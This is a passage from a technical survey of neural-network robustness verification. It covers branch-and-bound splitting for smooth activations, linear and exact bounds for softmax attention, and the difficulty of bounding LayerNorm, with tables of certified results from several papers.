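GenBaB searches for the split point that leaves the smallest total area between the bounding lines on both sides. This point is often not the middle of the range. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], splitting at 0 leaves a total area of 0.163, whereas splitting at 1.2 leaves 0.151. GenBaB runs the search before verification starts, for a grid of possible ranges between −5 and 5, and stores the results in a table that works for every image. This took between 49 and 112 seconds for the activation functions tested.

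GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each possible split would improve the output bound. Recomputing the whole bound for every candidate would take too long, so during the first pass it saves a linear bound on each neuron in terms of the network's input. For each candidate split, it updates only the lines that bound the operations directly using that neuron, then uses the saved bound to express the result in terms of the input.

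Shi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images altered by an attack (adversarial training) and verified the networks at ε = 1/255. For each network, they excluded images that plain CROWN could verify or for which an attack found a counterexample, and kept up to 100 of the rest. The time limit was 300 seconds per image. In the table, "4 × 100" means four layers with 100 neurons in each hidden layer.

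| Network | Proved with optimized slopes only | Proved with GenBaB |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 500 | 16 | 24 |
| Tanh, 4 × 100 | 25 | 49 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | 60 |
| Sine, 4 × 500 | 4 | 22 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 |

Splitting never makes these neurons exact, but it still helps considerably. It helps less in the wider networks and can help very little at larger radii. For the 4 × 100 GELU network, it raised the count from 39 to 65 at ε = 2/255 but only from 34 to 35 at ε = 8/255. The rows don't show which activation is easiest to verify, because each network had a different selection of images.

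Most of the gain for sigmoid came from a better rule for choosing which neuron to split. On the 4 × 100 sigmoid network, always splitting in the middle and choosing neurons with an adapted ReLU rule verified 34 images. The new rule raised this to 57, and the precomputed splitting points raised it to 58. On the GELU network of the same size, the new rule raised the count from 64 to 74 and the splitting points raised it to 82, so the splitting points mattered more there. On the 4 × 500 GELU network, however, the simplest version and the full method each verified 39 images.

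The LSTM results suggest that gates are harder to handle by splitting. Out of 100 images per model, GenBaB raised the number proved from 16 to 20 on one CIFAR-10 model and from 9 to 14 on a larger one.

Shi and colleagues also tested four vision transformers, which treat pieces of an image as tokens. These models contain ReLUs alongside products, divisions and exponentials. For one of them, splitting raised the number of images proved from 3 to 72, out of 92 without a known counterexample. Splitting only the ReLUs gave 70. In each of the four models, splitting the other operations as well added only one or two images. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from splitting the ReLUs, which a single split makes exact, although errors in the other operations may partly explain why 20 of the 92 images remained unproved.

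### The same architecture with different activations

The most direct way to compare activations is to train the same architecture with each one and run one verifier on all the networks. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2018 with CROWN's fixed lines. They took existing ReLU networks and tuned the training of the networks with other activations to reach similar accuracy. The table shows the perturbation radius that CROWN certified. It omits sigmoid for CIFAR-10 because those networks were much less accurate.

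| Activation | Digits, 3 layers of 1,024 | CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.0258 | 0.00114 |
| Sigmoid | 0.0212 | – |
| Arctan | 0.0136 | 0.00055 |
| Tanh | 0.0118 | 0.00055 |

ReLU comes out ahead, but the difference between sigmoid and tanh is a reason not to credit the activation functions themselves. The two are the same curve up to scaling, since

tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1.

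Any tanh network can therefore be rewritten as a sigmoid network of the same size by changing its weights and biases. The chords and tangents scale in the same way, so CROWN's bounds would be identical for both. Yet the sigmoid network's certified radius was almost twice the tanh network's. That difference must come from the trained weights, and the similar gap between ReLU and tanh could have the same cause.

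A certified radius also depends on both how robust the network is and how tightly the verifier can bound it. An attack helps separate the two, because the number of images on which it finds no counterexample is an upper limit on how many any verifier could prove robust. Kern and colleagues report this limit for six activations, using one convolutional architecture for digits at ε = 8/255 and another for CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255. Each entry shows how many images SLiR proved robust out of those on which the attack failed.

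| Activation | Formula | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | z · Φ(z) | 75 of 92 | 21 of 60 |
| Swish | z · σ(z) | 76 of 86 | 23 of 61 |
| Mish | z · tanh(ln(1 + eᶻ)) | 66 of 92 | 20 of 60 |
| LiSHT | z · tanh(z) | 86 of 95 | 0 of 56 |
| LogLog | 1 − exp(−eᶻ) | 32 of 85 | 28 of 39 |
| AtanSq | arctan(z)² − z | 25 of 88 | 16 of 59 |

GELU, Swish and Mish have similar shapes and similar results on both datasets. The ranking of the other activations changes between datasets. LiSHT has the best result on digits and the worst on CIFAR-10, where SLiR proved nothing for it, while LogLog moves from near the bottom on digits to the top on CIFAR-10. The results also depend on the verifier. SLiR handles GELU, Swish and Mish about equally well, but on the same networks α-CROWN proved 70 digit images for GELU, 47 for Swish and 6 for Mish.

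Repeating the training several times for each activation would show how much of the variation comes from the weights. Including ReLU networks and letting the verifier split neurons would help measure how much ReLU gains from splitting. Neither experiment measures this, because Kern and colleagues' comparison has no ReLU network and Zhang and colleagues' verifier doesn't split neurons.

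## Measured bounds for softmax attention

An activation function has a single input, so a verifier can enclose it between two lines. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both vary with the input, and divides by a sum over all tokens. A verifier has to bound each of these operations, and the bounds can get looser at each one.

### One attention head, step by step

Consider a head with two tokens in which the query, the keys and the values are single numbers. Over the input region, the query q and the two keys k₁ and k₂ each range over [−1, 1], while the values stay at 0 for the first token and 1 for the second. The similarity scores are s₁ = qk₁ and s₂ = qk₂, and the head's output is simply the weight on the second token:

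a₂ = exp(s₂) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)).

The output is lowest, at 0.119, when q = k₁ = 1 and k₂ = −1, and highest, at 0.881, when the two keys are swapped. A perfect verifier would compute exactly this range.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built the first robustness verifier for transformers. It bounds every quantity in the head above and below by linear functions of the perturbed word vectors, in this order:

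- It bounds each product of a query coordinate and a key coordinate, and adds up these bounds to get the scores.
- It bounds the exponential of each score by a chord above and a tangent below.
- It adds up the exponentials and bounds the reciprocal of the sum, again with a chord and a tangent.
- It multiplies each exponential by this reciprocal to get the weights.
- It multiplies the weights by the values and adds up the results.

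Three of the five steps multiply two changing quantities. Each step also takes its input ranges from the previous step, so a loose bound on a score loosens the bounds on every later step.

Attention also makes bounds slow to compute. CROWN normally traces each bound back through all earlier layers to the input. In attention every position depends on every other, so this requires a matrix for each pair of positions. Shi and colleagues avoid this by carrying the bounds forward through attention and tracing them back only through the other layers. On small models trained on Yelp reviews, this cut the time from about 140 seconds to 26, while the average certified radius fell only from 0.947 to 0.946.

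### Planes above and below a product

The graph of z = qk is a saddle, and a verifier needs one plane above it and one below. Suppose q ranges over [l_q, u_q] and k over [l_k, u_k]. Then q − l_q and u_k − k are both nonnegative, and so is their product. Multiplying it out gives an upper plane:

qk ≤ u_k·q + l_q·k − l_q·u_k.

The same argument with (q − l_q)(k − l_k) gives a lower plane:

qk ≥ l_k·q + l_q·k − l_q·l_k.

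These are the planes that Shi and colleagues use. They proved that no other plane leaves less volume between itself and the saddle. But measuring from the opposite ends of the ranges gives a second pair. For the upper bound, (u_q − q)(k − l_k) ≥ 0 leads to

qk ≤ l_k·q + u_q·k − u_q·l_k.

This dual plane leaves exactly the same volume, so the choice between the two was arbitrary, and the verifier always takes the first.

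For q and k in [−1, 1], the first upper plane is q − k + 1. It reaches 3 at q = 1 and k = −1, where the true product is −1. The dual plane, k − q + 1, reaches 3 at q = −1 and k = 1. Their average is the constant 1, which is the true maximum of the product. All three planes leave the same volume above the saddle surface qk, so comparing volumes can't determine which plane is best.

In the example head, a verifier that takes the score ranges from the single planes can only bound both scores to [−3, 3]. Even with an exact treatment of softmax, it can prove only that the output is at least 0.0025. With the averaged planes, the scores range over [−1, 1], and the provable minimum is 0.119.

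For other ranges too, the average of the two planes is the saddle's tangent plane at the center of the box, raised by the product of the two half-widths. For a query in [0.9, 1.1] and a key in [1.9, 2.1], the average lies at most 0.02 above the true product, while either single plane can lie 0.04 above it. Halving both ranges cuts these errors to a quarter, so the error from products is small at very small perturbation radii but grows quickly as the radius increases.

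### BuFFeT: choosing the mixture

In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) let a verifier optimize the choice between the two upper planes, U₁ and U₂. Their pointwise minimum is a tighter bound than either plane alone, but it is piecewise linear, and tracking both planes through every product would make the number of cases grow exponentially. For a 32-word sentence, a layer with eight heads of 64 coordinates each has more than half a million products in its attention scores alone.

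Their method, BuFFeT, rewrites the crease as a ReLU:

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

Replacing the ReLU with its usual lower line αz, where α lies between 0 and 1, gives

(1 − α)·U₁ + α·U₂,

which is a single plane again. Setting α = 0 gives the plane from 2020, α = 1 gives its dual, and α = ½ gives the average. Every value in between is also a valid bound, so BuFFeT can tune α for each product by gradient descent, just as α-CROWN tunes the slopes for ReLUs.

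The tuning is needed because the best mixture depends on what the rest of the network does with the product. Suppose later layers turn the product into qk − q + k, with both variables still in [−1, 1]. The first plane bounds this by (q − k + 1) − q + k = 1, which is exact. The average bounds it by 1 − q + k, which can reach 3.

Liu and colleagues tested ten sentiment classifiers, five trained on film reviews (SST) and five on Yelp reviews. Each group of five consisted of transformers with one, two, three and six layers and TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers. For each classifier they ran 140 tasks, 1,400 in all. In each task one word's vector may move, and they searched for the largest radius that each method could certify. The baseline was the 2020 verifier. With one layer, the results were almost the same. In the best cases, BuFFeT certified radii 3.6 times larger than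 the baseline with six layers and about 2.7 times larger with TinyBERT. The optimized version did worse than the baseline in only one task.

BuFFeT's average search on the six-layer film-review model took about 16 minutes, compared with 11 seconds for the baseline. A faster version, which sets each α to 0 or 1 by a rule, takes at most 1.7 times as long as the baseline and reached radii up to 1.8 times larger. The rule picks a plane by checking whether U₁ − U₂ extends further above zero or below it. But with the ranges computed as the paper describes, U₁ − U₂ always extends equally far in both directions, by the product of the widths of the two ranges. The rule therefore always ends in a tie and does not explain the larger radii, which probably come from how the program breaks ties or from rounding.

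### Softmax bounds from 2020 to 2023

Splitting softmax into an exponential, a reciprocal and a product can give very loose bounds. The tangent line used as a lower bound on an exponential can fall to zero or below at the left end of the range, which would leave the reciprocal of the sum with no upper bound. Shi and colleagues move the tangent point so that the line just stays positive. For two scores that range independently over [−1, 1], the resulting upper bound on the reciprocal is about 50, while its true maximum is 1.36.

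DeepT, the verifier in *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021), instead uses zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reached from a center by moving along several directions, called generators, each scaled by any amount between −1 and 1 (*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, 2026). Quantities that share a generator stay linked. If u = 1 + 0.5e and v = 1 − 0.5e, where e is anything in [−1, 1], a zonotope gives u + v = 2 exactly, while separate intervals give [1, 3]. Affine layers preserve zonotopes exactly, but the verifier has to enclose the results of products and exponentials in larger zonotopes.

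DeepT also handles softmax better. It divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the numerator, which for the example head gives

a₂ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₁ − s₂)).

This form needs no product, and the difference s₁ − s₂ accounts for what the two scores have in common. DeepT also enforces the constraint that the weights sum to one, which the 2020 verifier ignores. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* reports average certified radii 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method. DeepT could also certify long texts in which an attacker may replace every word with any of its synonyms. Checking each combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer. BuFFeT gains up to 3.6 times over the 2020 verifier, but its experiments do not include DeepT, so it is unclear which of the two is tighter.

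*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives two pairs of curved bounds. The first pair keeps the exponential and the reciprocal wherever they curve in the direction the bound requires, and replaces them with chords elsewhere. The second pair starts from the logarithm of a weight, log a₁ = s₁ − log(exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)), where K is the number of tokens. The subtracted term is a convex function called log-sum-exp. The paper proves that the first pair is always at least as tight as the older linear bounds, and that the log-sum-exp upper bound is at least as tight as the first pair's upper bound. The log-sum-exp lower bound is in general at least as tight as the first pair's only when there are two tokens.

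The table compares the formulas' bounds on one token's weight when there are two tokens. The two scores are nominally equal, so the true weight is 0.5, but their difference may range over [−2, 2].

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds at each step | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Exponential and reciprocal, kept curved | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Two lines around the sigmoid | 0.47 | 0.53 |

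Softmax over two tokens is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores, so a verifier can bound it with the chord and tangent rules for activation functions, as in the last row. The resulting bounds are far tighter than those in the other rows because this method never splits the function into parts. With three or more tokens, each weight depends on more than one difference, so the method does not apply.

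CROWN-style verifiers require planes as bounds, so Wei and colleagues also derive planes that touch the curved bounds. On a small attention network that classified 98.2% of handwritten digits correctly, these planes raised the share of images certified at ε = 0.02 from 30% to as much as 72%. On a film-review transformer, the certified share rose only from 26.4% to 28.2% at the largest radius they tried and didn't change at the two smallest.

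### The exact optimum over a box of scores

All these methods bound the weights first and then combine them with the values. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, bound the weighted average directly. By the time CROWN reaches a softmax, it has a range [lⱼ, uⱼ] for each score, and each token j has a coefficient cⱼ that states how much its weight contributes to the property. The verifier needs the minimum of

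F(s) = (c₁·exp(s₁) + … + c_K·exp(s_K)) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

over all scores in their ranges.

The first step is to substitute yⱼ = exp(sⱼ). Each yⱼ is positive and ranges from exp(lⱼ) to exp(uⱼ), and the exponentials are gone:

R(y) = (c₁y₁ + … + c_K·y_K) / (y₁ + … + y_K).

If we fix every variable except yᵢ, R has the form (cᵢyᵢ + A)/(yᵢ + D), where A and D collect the fixed terms. Its derivative is (cᵢD − A)/(yᵢ + D)², whose sign doesn't depend on yᵢ. R is therefore increasing, decreasing or constant in yᵢ, so we can move yᵢ to one end of its range without increasing R. Doing this for each variable in turn shows that R attains its minimum at some corner of the box.

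A box with K scores has 2ᴷ corners, but most of them can't be optimal. R is a weighted average of the coefficients, so shifting weight from coefficients above the average to those below it lowers R. At the minimum, tokens with coefficients below the average therefore have their highest scores, and tokens with coefficients above it have their lowest. If we sort the coefficients from smallest to largest, the optimal corner sets the first m scores to their upper bounds and the rest to their lower bounds, for some m from 0 to K, which leaves K + 1 candidates. With 64 tokens, we check 65 candidates instead of 2⁶⁴ corners, and running sums make each candidate quick to evaluate.

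The example head has c = (0, 1) and both scores in [−1, 1], so there are three candidates:

- With both scores low, the weights are equal and F = 0.5.
- With the first score high and the second low, F = e⁻¹/(e + e⁻¹) = 0.119.
- With both scores high, F = 0.5 again.

The minimum is 0.119, which is also the head's true minimum.

This method's lower bound is exact, meaning that some scores within the ranges attain it. Rezazadeh and Davoodi conclude that no sound verifier can prove a higher one from only the coefficients and the separate score ranges. A tighter proof must use correlations, either among the scores or between scores and values. Suppose the two tokens in the example are copies of one word and always change together. Then k₁ = k₂, the scores are always equal, and the output is exactly 0.5 for every input. Each score still ranges over [−1, 1], so a verifier that uses only these ranges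 cannot prove a lower bound above 0.119.

### What the exact optimum gains in practice

Rezazadeh and Davoodi build their verifier, Vertex-CROWN, around this step. CROWN supplies the score ranges and lower bounds on the coefficients, and the exact solver handles each row of attention weights. They first tested Vertex-CROWN on small classifiers that split each digit image into patches and treat the patches as tokens. Certified shares here count only images that the network classifies correctly.

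| Task | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains are large when the task is to tell zeros from ones. With all ten digits, the verifier must rule out nine wrong answers for each image, and most images remain unverified even at ε = 0.02.

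Gains are also smaller when nonlinear layers follow the attention, as they do in any real transformer. For these models, the verifier computes both the CROWN and Vertex-CROWN bounds and keeps the better one. On Fashion-MNIST clothing images at ε = 0.02, this raised certified accuracy from 5.6% to 14.0% for a network that classified 70.8% of the unaltered images correctly. On grayscale CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.01, certified accuracy rose from 0.4% to 2.6%, with an accuracy of only 34.6% on unaltered images.

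The paper also compares Vertex-CROWN with stronger verifiers on synthetic four-token attention blocks and on a residual block, which adds the attention output to its input. Branch and bound ran for up to ten minutes per problem.

| Block | CROWN | α-CROWN | Branch and bound | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, width 16, ε = 0.05 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 4 tokens, width 32, ε = 0.03 | 8.3% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
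| Residual block, ε = 0.03 | 31.3% | 41.0% | – | 33.7% |
| Residual block, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 6.7% | – | 16.3% |

The first two rows cover 24 problems each, so the lead over α-CROWN in the first row is three problems. The difference in time is clearer, with Vertex-CROWN taking under 0.1 seconds per problem, α-CROWN 1.5 to 3.7 seconds, and branch and bound several minutes. In the third row, α-CROWN does better because it can adjust slopes throughout the block, while the exact solver improves only the softmax bounds.

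### Softmax, products, depth and token count as sources of looseness

The share of looseness that comes from softmax varies between models. Liu and colleagues compared better softmax bounds with better product bounds on their three-layer film-review model at a fixed radius. The log-sum-exp bounds of Wei and colleagues improved the provable margin by 1.2% on average, BuFFeT's product planes by 0.5%, and both together by 1.6%. The gains almost add up, which is consistent with the two methods removing different errors. BuFFeT ran for only 100 optimization steps, so its figure may understate the gain possible from better product bounds. Both gains are much smaller than those on digit images, where better softmax bounds alone could more than double the share certified.

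Once a verifier solves the softmax exactly, other errors dominate. Rezazadeh and Davoodi measured these errors on tiny networks at ε = 0.2. For a single row of attention, exact optimization improved the bound by 0.048 over the log-sum-exp method and left a gap of 0.205. Treating the scores as independent accounted for 0.048 of that gap, and bounding the values separately from the scores accounted for the other 0.157. In another example, relaxing the ReLU layer after the attention loosened the bound by 0.625. This fits GenBaB's result on vision transformers, where splitting the ReLUs brought nearly all of the benefit.

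Depth compounds all of these errors. The table shows average radii from Shi and colleagues, measured in Euclidean distance, for Yelp reviews in which one word's vector may move. The last column gives the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the model's answer, so no verifier could certify a larger radius.

| Layers | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the answer |
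|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The limit in the last column hardly changes with depth, but the radius certified with linear bounds falls from 48% of that limit to 7%. The radius certified with interval bound propagation shrinks by a factor of several hundred or more with each layer. Part of the gap between the certified radius and the limit may be real vulnerability, since a vector that belongs to no word could change the answer at a smaller distance. On film reviews, the certified radius fell more slowly, from 0.454 with one layer to 0.173 with three.

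*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found the same pattern in a synthetic four-layer transformer. When its verifier passed zonotope-like sets through the network layer by layer at ε = 0.005, it certified 12.5% of the queries at layer 2 and none at layer 3. Replacing all the earlier layers with a single linear approximation restored the lost certificates, but this method estimates the approximation error from 30 sampled inputs. The error could be larger on other inputs, so the restored certificates are not strict proofs.

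In a synthetic sweep by Rezazadeh and Davoodi at ε = 0.02, certification rates fell as inputs got longer, mostly because the longer problems chosen had properties that were closer to being false. The sweep used 600 random attention problems at each length. Vertex-Softmax certified 18% of them with four tokens and 0.7% with 16, and neither it nor the log-sum-exp method certified any with 32 or more. The average margin left by the best attack shrank from 0.25 with four tokens to 0.07 with 32 and 0.01 with 128. Over the same range, the average gap between the proved bound and the attack grew only from 0.46 to 0.54, so the sweep is weak evidence that longer inputs are harder to bound. In the digit classifiers, the version with 49 tokens was even easier to certify than the one with 16. The amount of computation does clearly grow with length, because the number of scores grows with the square of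 the number of tokens.

### Distance from deployed models

The deepest model in BuFFeT's experiments is a six-layer classifier with 512 coordinates per token that processes single reviews. Vertex-CROWN's models have one block and at most 49 tokens. Language models in ordinary use have dozens of layers, process thousands of tokens and generate text instead of assigning one of two labels. Liu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues also trained their sentiment transformers with a simplified normalization layer that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In 2020, Shi and colleagues left out BERT, a standard pretrained model with 12 or more layers, because no available method could bound it tightly.

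The properties are also limited, since most of the sentiment experiments let only one word change, within a ball around that word's vector. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a ball may contain few vectors of real words, so a larger certified radius need not cover any more synonyms. DeepT's synonym certificates cover changes closer to an attack that someone could carry out.

A designer could also replace softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear alternative that gives many tokens a weight of exactly zero. According to Liu and colleagues, transformers that use sparsemax can be verified exactly, but the method scales less well than linear bounds. It has to solve an optimization problem with quadratic constraints, because the network still multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values.

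## Measured bounds for normalization layers

The sentiment transformers in Shi et al. and Liu et al. leave out LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation, which is hard to bound because the standard deviation changes with the input. RMSNorm is hard to bound for the same reason, but BatchNorm is not.

### Folding BatchNorm into a neighboring layer

Suppose a trained BatchNorm layer, with its fixed mean μ and variance s², follows an affine layer Ax + b, and let g stand for γ/√(s² + c), where c is the stabilizing constant. For each coordinate, the two layers together compute

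g(Ax + b − μ) + β = (gA)x + g(b − μ) + β,

which is again an affine layer. For example, take the affine layer 2x + 1 with μ = 3, s² = 4, γ = 6 and β = 5, and ignore c. Then g = 3, and the merged layer is 6x − 1. A verifier can merge BatchNorm into the affine layer after it in the same way. Merging leaves the same neurons undecided.

The merged network equals the original in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make their outputs differ. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) used the same algebra to merge normalization layers with a fixed standard deviation into their neighbors, and at first found a large discrepancy between the two versions. The discrepancy came from comparing them in 16-bit arithmetic, so the verification runs use 32-bit numbers and the exported network uses exact fractions.

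### LayerNorm, one step at a time

Shi and colleagues break LayerNorm into elementary steps, as they do with softmax, and bound each one by linear functions.

| Step | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean from each coordinate | exact | exact |
| Square the result | chord | tangent |
| Average the squares and add c | exact | exact |
| Take the square root | tangent | chord |
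| Take the reciprocal | chord | tangent |
| Multiply by the centered coordinate | plane | plane |

The paper bounds the reciprocal separately because no simple formula was found for planes that bound a quotient. For a product, a plane is a valid bound if it lies on the correct side of the surface at the four corners of the box. A quotient can cross the plane between the corners, so checking the corners is not enough.

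With interval bound propagation, even subtracting the mean can introduce an error. The documentation of LeanCert, a library of verified interval arithmetic, gives the example of coordinates that lie in [0.9, 1.1]. Their mean lies in the same range, so interval arithmetic gives [−0.2, 0.2] for a coordinate minus the mean. The difference is always 0 if all the coordinates rise and fall together, but if 256 coordinates vary independently, its true range is about [−0.199, 0.199], and the interval is nearly right. Linear bounds avoid the error in both cases because subtracting the mean is an affine operation.

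According to Shi and colleagues, the squares cause the most trouble. The lower bound on a square must not fall below zero, because the next step takes a square root. If a centered coordinate can be positive or negative, the only tangent that meets this condition is the flat line at zero. When many coordinates can change sign, the lower bound on the standard deviation becomes very small, and dividing by it makes the output bounds very wide.

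The computed bound on the reciprocal of the standard deviation can be large even when no input in the region has a small standard deviation. Take a vector with coordinates −1, 0 and 1, each of which may move by 0.8. Each centered coordinate can then reach zero, so bounding them separately gives a lower bound of 0 on the variance. If the constant c added to the variance is 0.00001, a common choice, the bound on the reciprocal is 1/√c, or about 316. But the first coordinate never rises above −0.2 and the third never falls below 0.2, so the true standard deviation is at least 0.163 and the reciprocal is at most about 6.1.

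### Vectors with nearly equal coordinates

LayerNorm can also be very sensitive to its input, and no verifier can remove this by finding better bounds. Consider the vector (t, −t). Its mean is 0 and its variance is t², so without γ and β the first output is

t / √(t² + c).

For c = 0.00001, the slope at t = 0 is 1/√c, or about 316. The output always lies between −1 and 1, and it rises from −0.95 to 0.95 as t increases from −0.01 to 0.01.

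The table compares the true range of the output with the range obtained by bounding every step with intervals. The last column adds the constraint that the output stays within [−1, 1].

| Range of t | True output | Step by step | Step by step, capped at ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.9, 1.1] | about 1 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 0.82 to 1 |
| [−0.001, 0.001] | −0.30 to 0.30 | −0.32 to 0.32 | −0.32 to 0.32 |
| [−0.01, 0.01] | −0.95 to 0.95 | −3.2 to 3.2 | −1 to 1 |
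| [−0.1, 0.1] | −1 to 1 | −32 to 32 | −1 to 1 |

In the second row, the step-by-step bound is almost exact, and the output range is wide because the layer itself magnifies small changes. In the last row, most of the width comes from bounding the numerator and the denominator separately.

With two coordinates, the output is an S-shaped function of t alone, so a verifier could bound it with the chord and tangent rules for tanh. With more coordinates, the output depends on several variables and these rules no longer apply.

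The steep slope also makes global Lipschitz constants useless for certification. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that layer normalization affects a transformer's Lipschitz continuity. Without γ, one LayerNorm layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1/√c. Multiplying the constants of five such layers gives about 3 × 10¹², without including attention or any other component.

RMSNorm gives the same output as LayerNorm for (t, −t), because the mean is already 0. The two layers differ for vectors whose coordinates are large and nearly equal. For (100 + t, 100 − t), LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 100 and is as steep as it is for (t, −t), while the first output of RMSNorm stays within about 0.0001 of 1 for t in [−0.01, 0.01]. RMSNorm is steep only near the zero vector. A verifier still has to bound its squares, root, reciprocal and product, so step-by-step bounds can fail for the same reason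 as with LayerNorm.

### Bounds based on the size of the output

The cap of 1 in the example is a special case of a general limit. *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (2026) shows that, without γ and β, the squares of LayerNorm's d output coordinates sum to exactly d·v/(v + c), where v is the variance of the input. The sum is therefore always less than d. The outputs themselves sum to 0, so if one of them equals z, the others sum to −z and their squares add up to at least z²/(d − 1). Together these facts give

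z² + z²/(d − 1) ≤ d, and hence |z| ≤ √(d − 1).

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses this limit in its verifier. Each coordinate of a LayerNorm output lies within |γ|·√(d − 1) of β, however large the input region is and however loose the bounds from earlier layers have become. The bounds can still widen inside the attention and feed-forward parts of the next layer.

The limit is loose for wide networks. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the width d is 768 and the limit is 27.7, while the average squared output is about 1. The limit therefore helps only when other bounds are already very loose.

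The limit on the vector's length is much stronger than separate limits on its coordinates. Suppose a neuron in the next layer multiplies all 768 coordinates by weights of 0.1 or −0.1. If the verifier uses only the limit of 27.7 on each coordinate's absolute value, it can bound the weighted sum only by about 2,127. If it also uses the limit of √768 on the vector's length, the bound falls to 76.8.

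RMSNorm has a similar limit. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that the length of RMSNorm's output is at most √d times the largest absolute value in γ, and uses this to prove that a transformer's predictions stay bounded for every input. A verifier could also use this limit, but none of the experiments described here tests bounds for RMSNorm, which most current language models use.

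*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* keeps the division by the standard deviation in its tests on GPT-2. The verifier tries to prove that an attention head keeps giving its highest weight to the same token when every coordinate of every token's vector may move by up to 0.001. In the first layer, it certified 70.2% of cases and attacks found counterexamples for 27.3%, which left 2.5% undecided. Interval bounds certified 52.3%, and CROWN 43.5%. In the second layer, the verifier certified 47.9%, and counterexamples showed that at most 78.1% could be certified. The 47.9% relies on the sampled error estimates described in the section on attention.

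The first-layer result shows that a verifier can handle one LayerNorm before the attention scores when the region is small. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the output cap, because the methods also treat query-key products differently.

A small region helps because the standard deviation cannot change by more than the largest change in any coordinate. If the standard deviation starts at 1 and no coordinate moves by more than 0.01, it stays between 0.99 and 1.01, so LayerNorm is almost an affine map over that region.

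### Certified radii with and without the division

Shi and colleagues measured how much the division matters by training three versions of their sentiment classifiers. The first used standard LayerNorm, the second only subtracted the mean and applied γ and β, and the third had no normalization. Standard LayerNorm appears once after the word vectors and twice in each transformer layer, so a two-layer model contains five LayerNorms. The table gives Euclidean distances for moving one word's vector, averaged over ten sentences.

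| Reviews and layers | Normalization | Accuracy | Certified radius | Nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | standard | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.4 |
| Yelp, 1 | no division | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.0 |
| Yelp, 1 | none | 91.4% | 0.447 | 0.9 |
| Yelp, 2 | standard | 92.0% | 0.002 | 15.5 |
| Yelp, 2 | no division | 91.5% | 0.149 | 1.1 |
| Yelp, 2 | none | 91.5% | 0.154 | 1.0 |
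| Film, 1 | standard | 83.0% | 0.013 | 15.6 |
| Film, 1 | no division | 83.2% | 0.454 | 0.7 |
| Film, 1 | none | 83.0% | 0.447 | 0.6 |
| Film, 2 | standard | 82.5% | 0.003 | 15.6 |
| Film, 2 | no division | 83.5% | 0.315 | 0.6 |
| Film, 2 | none | 83.5% | 0.306 | 0.6 |

Removing LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation made the certified radius between 25 and roughly 100 times larger. Removing normalization entirely had about the same effect, which is consistent with the division causing the problem, since subtracting the mean is affine. The division reduces the radius more in deeper networks. On Yelp reviews, adding a second layer cut the certified radius to about a tenth with standard LayerNorm, but only to about a third without the division.

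Removing the division lowered accuracy on Yelp by at most half a percentage point and slightly raised it on film reviews. These small networks also train well without any normalization, so the result is weak evidence about deep language models.

The larger radii do not show that the altered models are more robust. The nearest word that changes the answer is at least about 15 times farther away in the standard models than in the altered ones. This may be partly because LayerNorm gives almost the same output when its input vector is multiplied by ten. Training can then spread the word vectors out without changing what the network computes, which would make distances in the two kinds of model hard to compare. The gap in certification is even wider when each radius is measured as a fraction of the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer. For one-layer Yelp models, the certified radius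 is 48% of that distance without the division in LayerNorm and 0.13% with it.

Some of this gap could also reflect real fragility, because LayerNorm's steep slope might let the answer change at nearby vectors that don't correspond to any word. Shi and colleagues' experiment cannot distinguish this fragility from loose bounds.

Six years later, Liu and colleagues trained transformers without the variance in LayerNorm. Their accuracies were 82.3% to 83.2% on film reviews and 91.2% to 91.4% on Yelp, close to those in the table. These results do not show how much accuracy six-layer models lose when the variance is removed, because there are no matching models with standard LayerNorm.

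### What a certificate for the altered model covers

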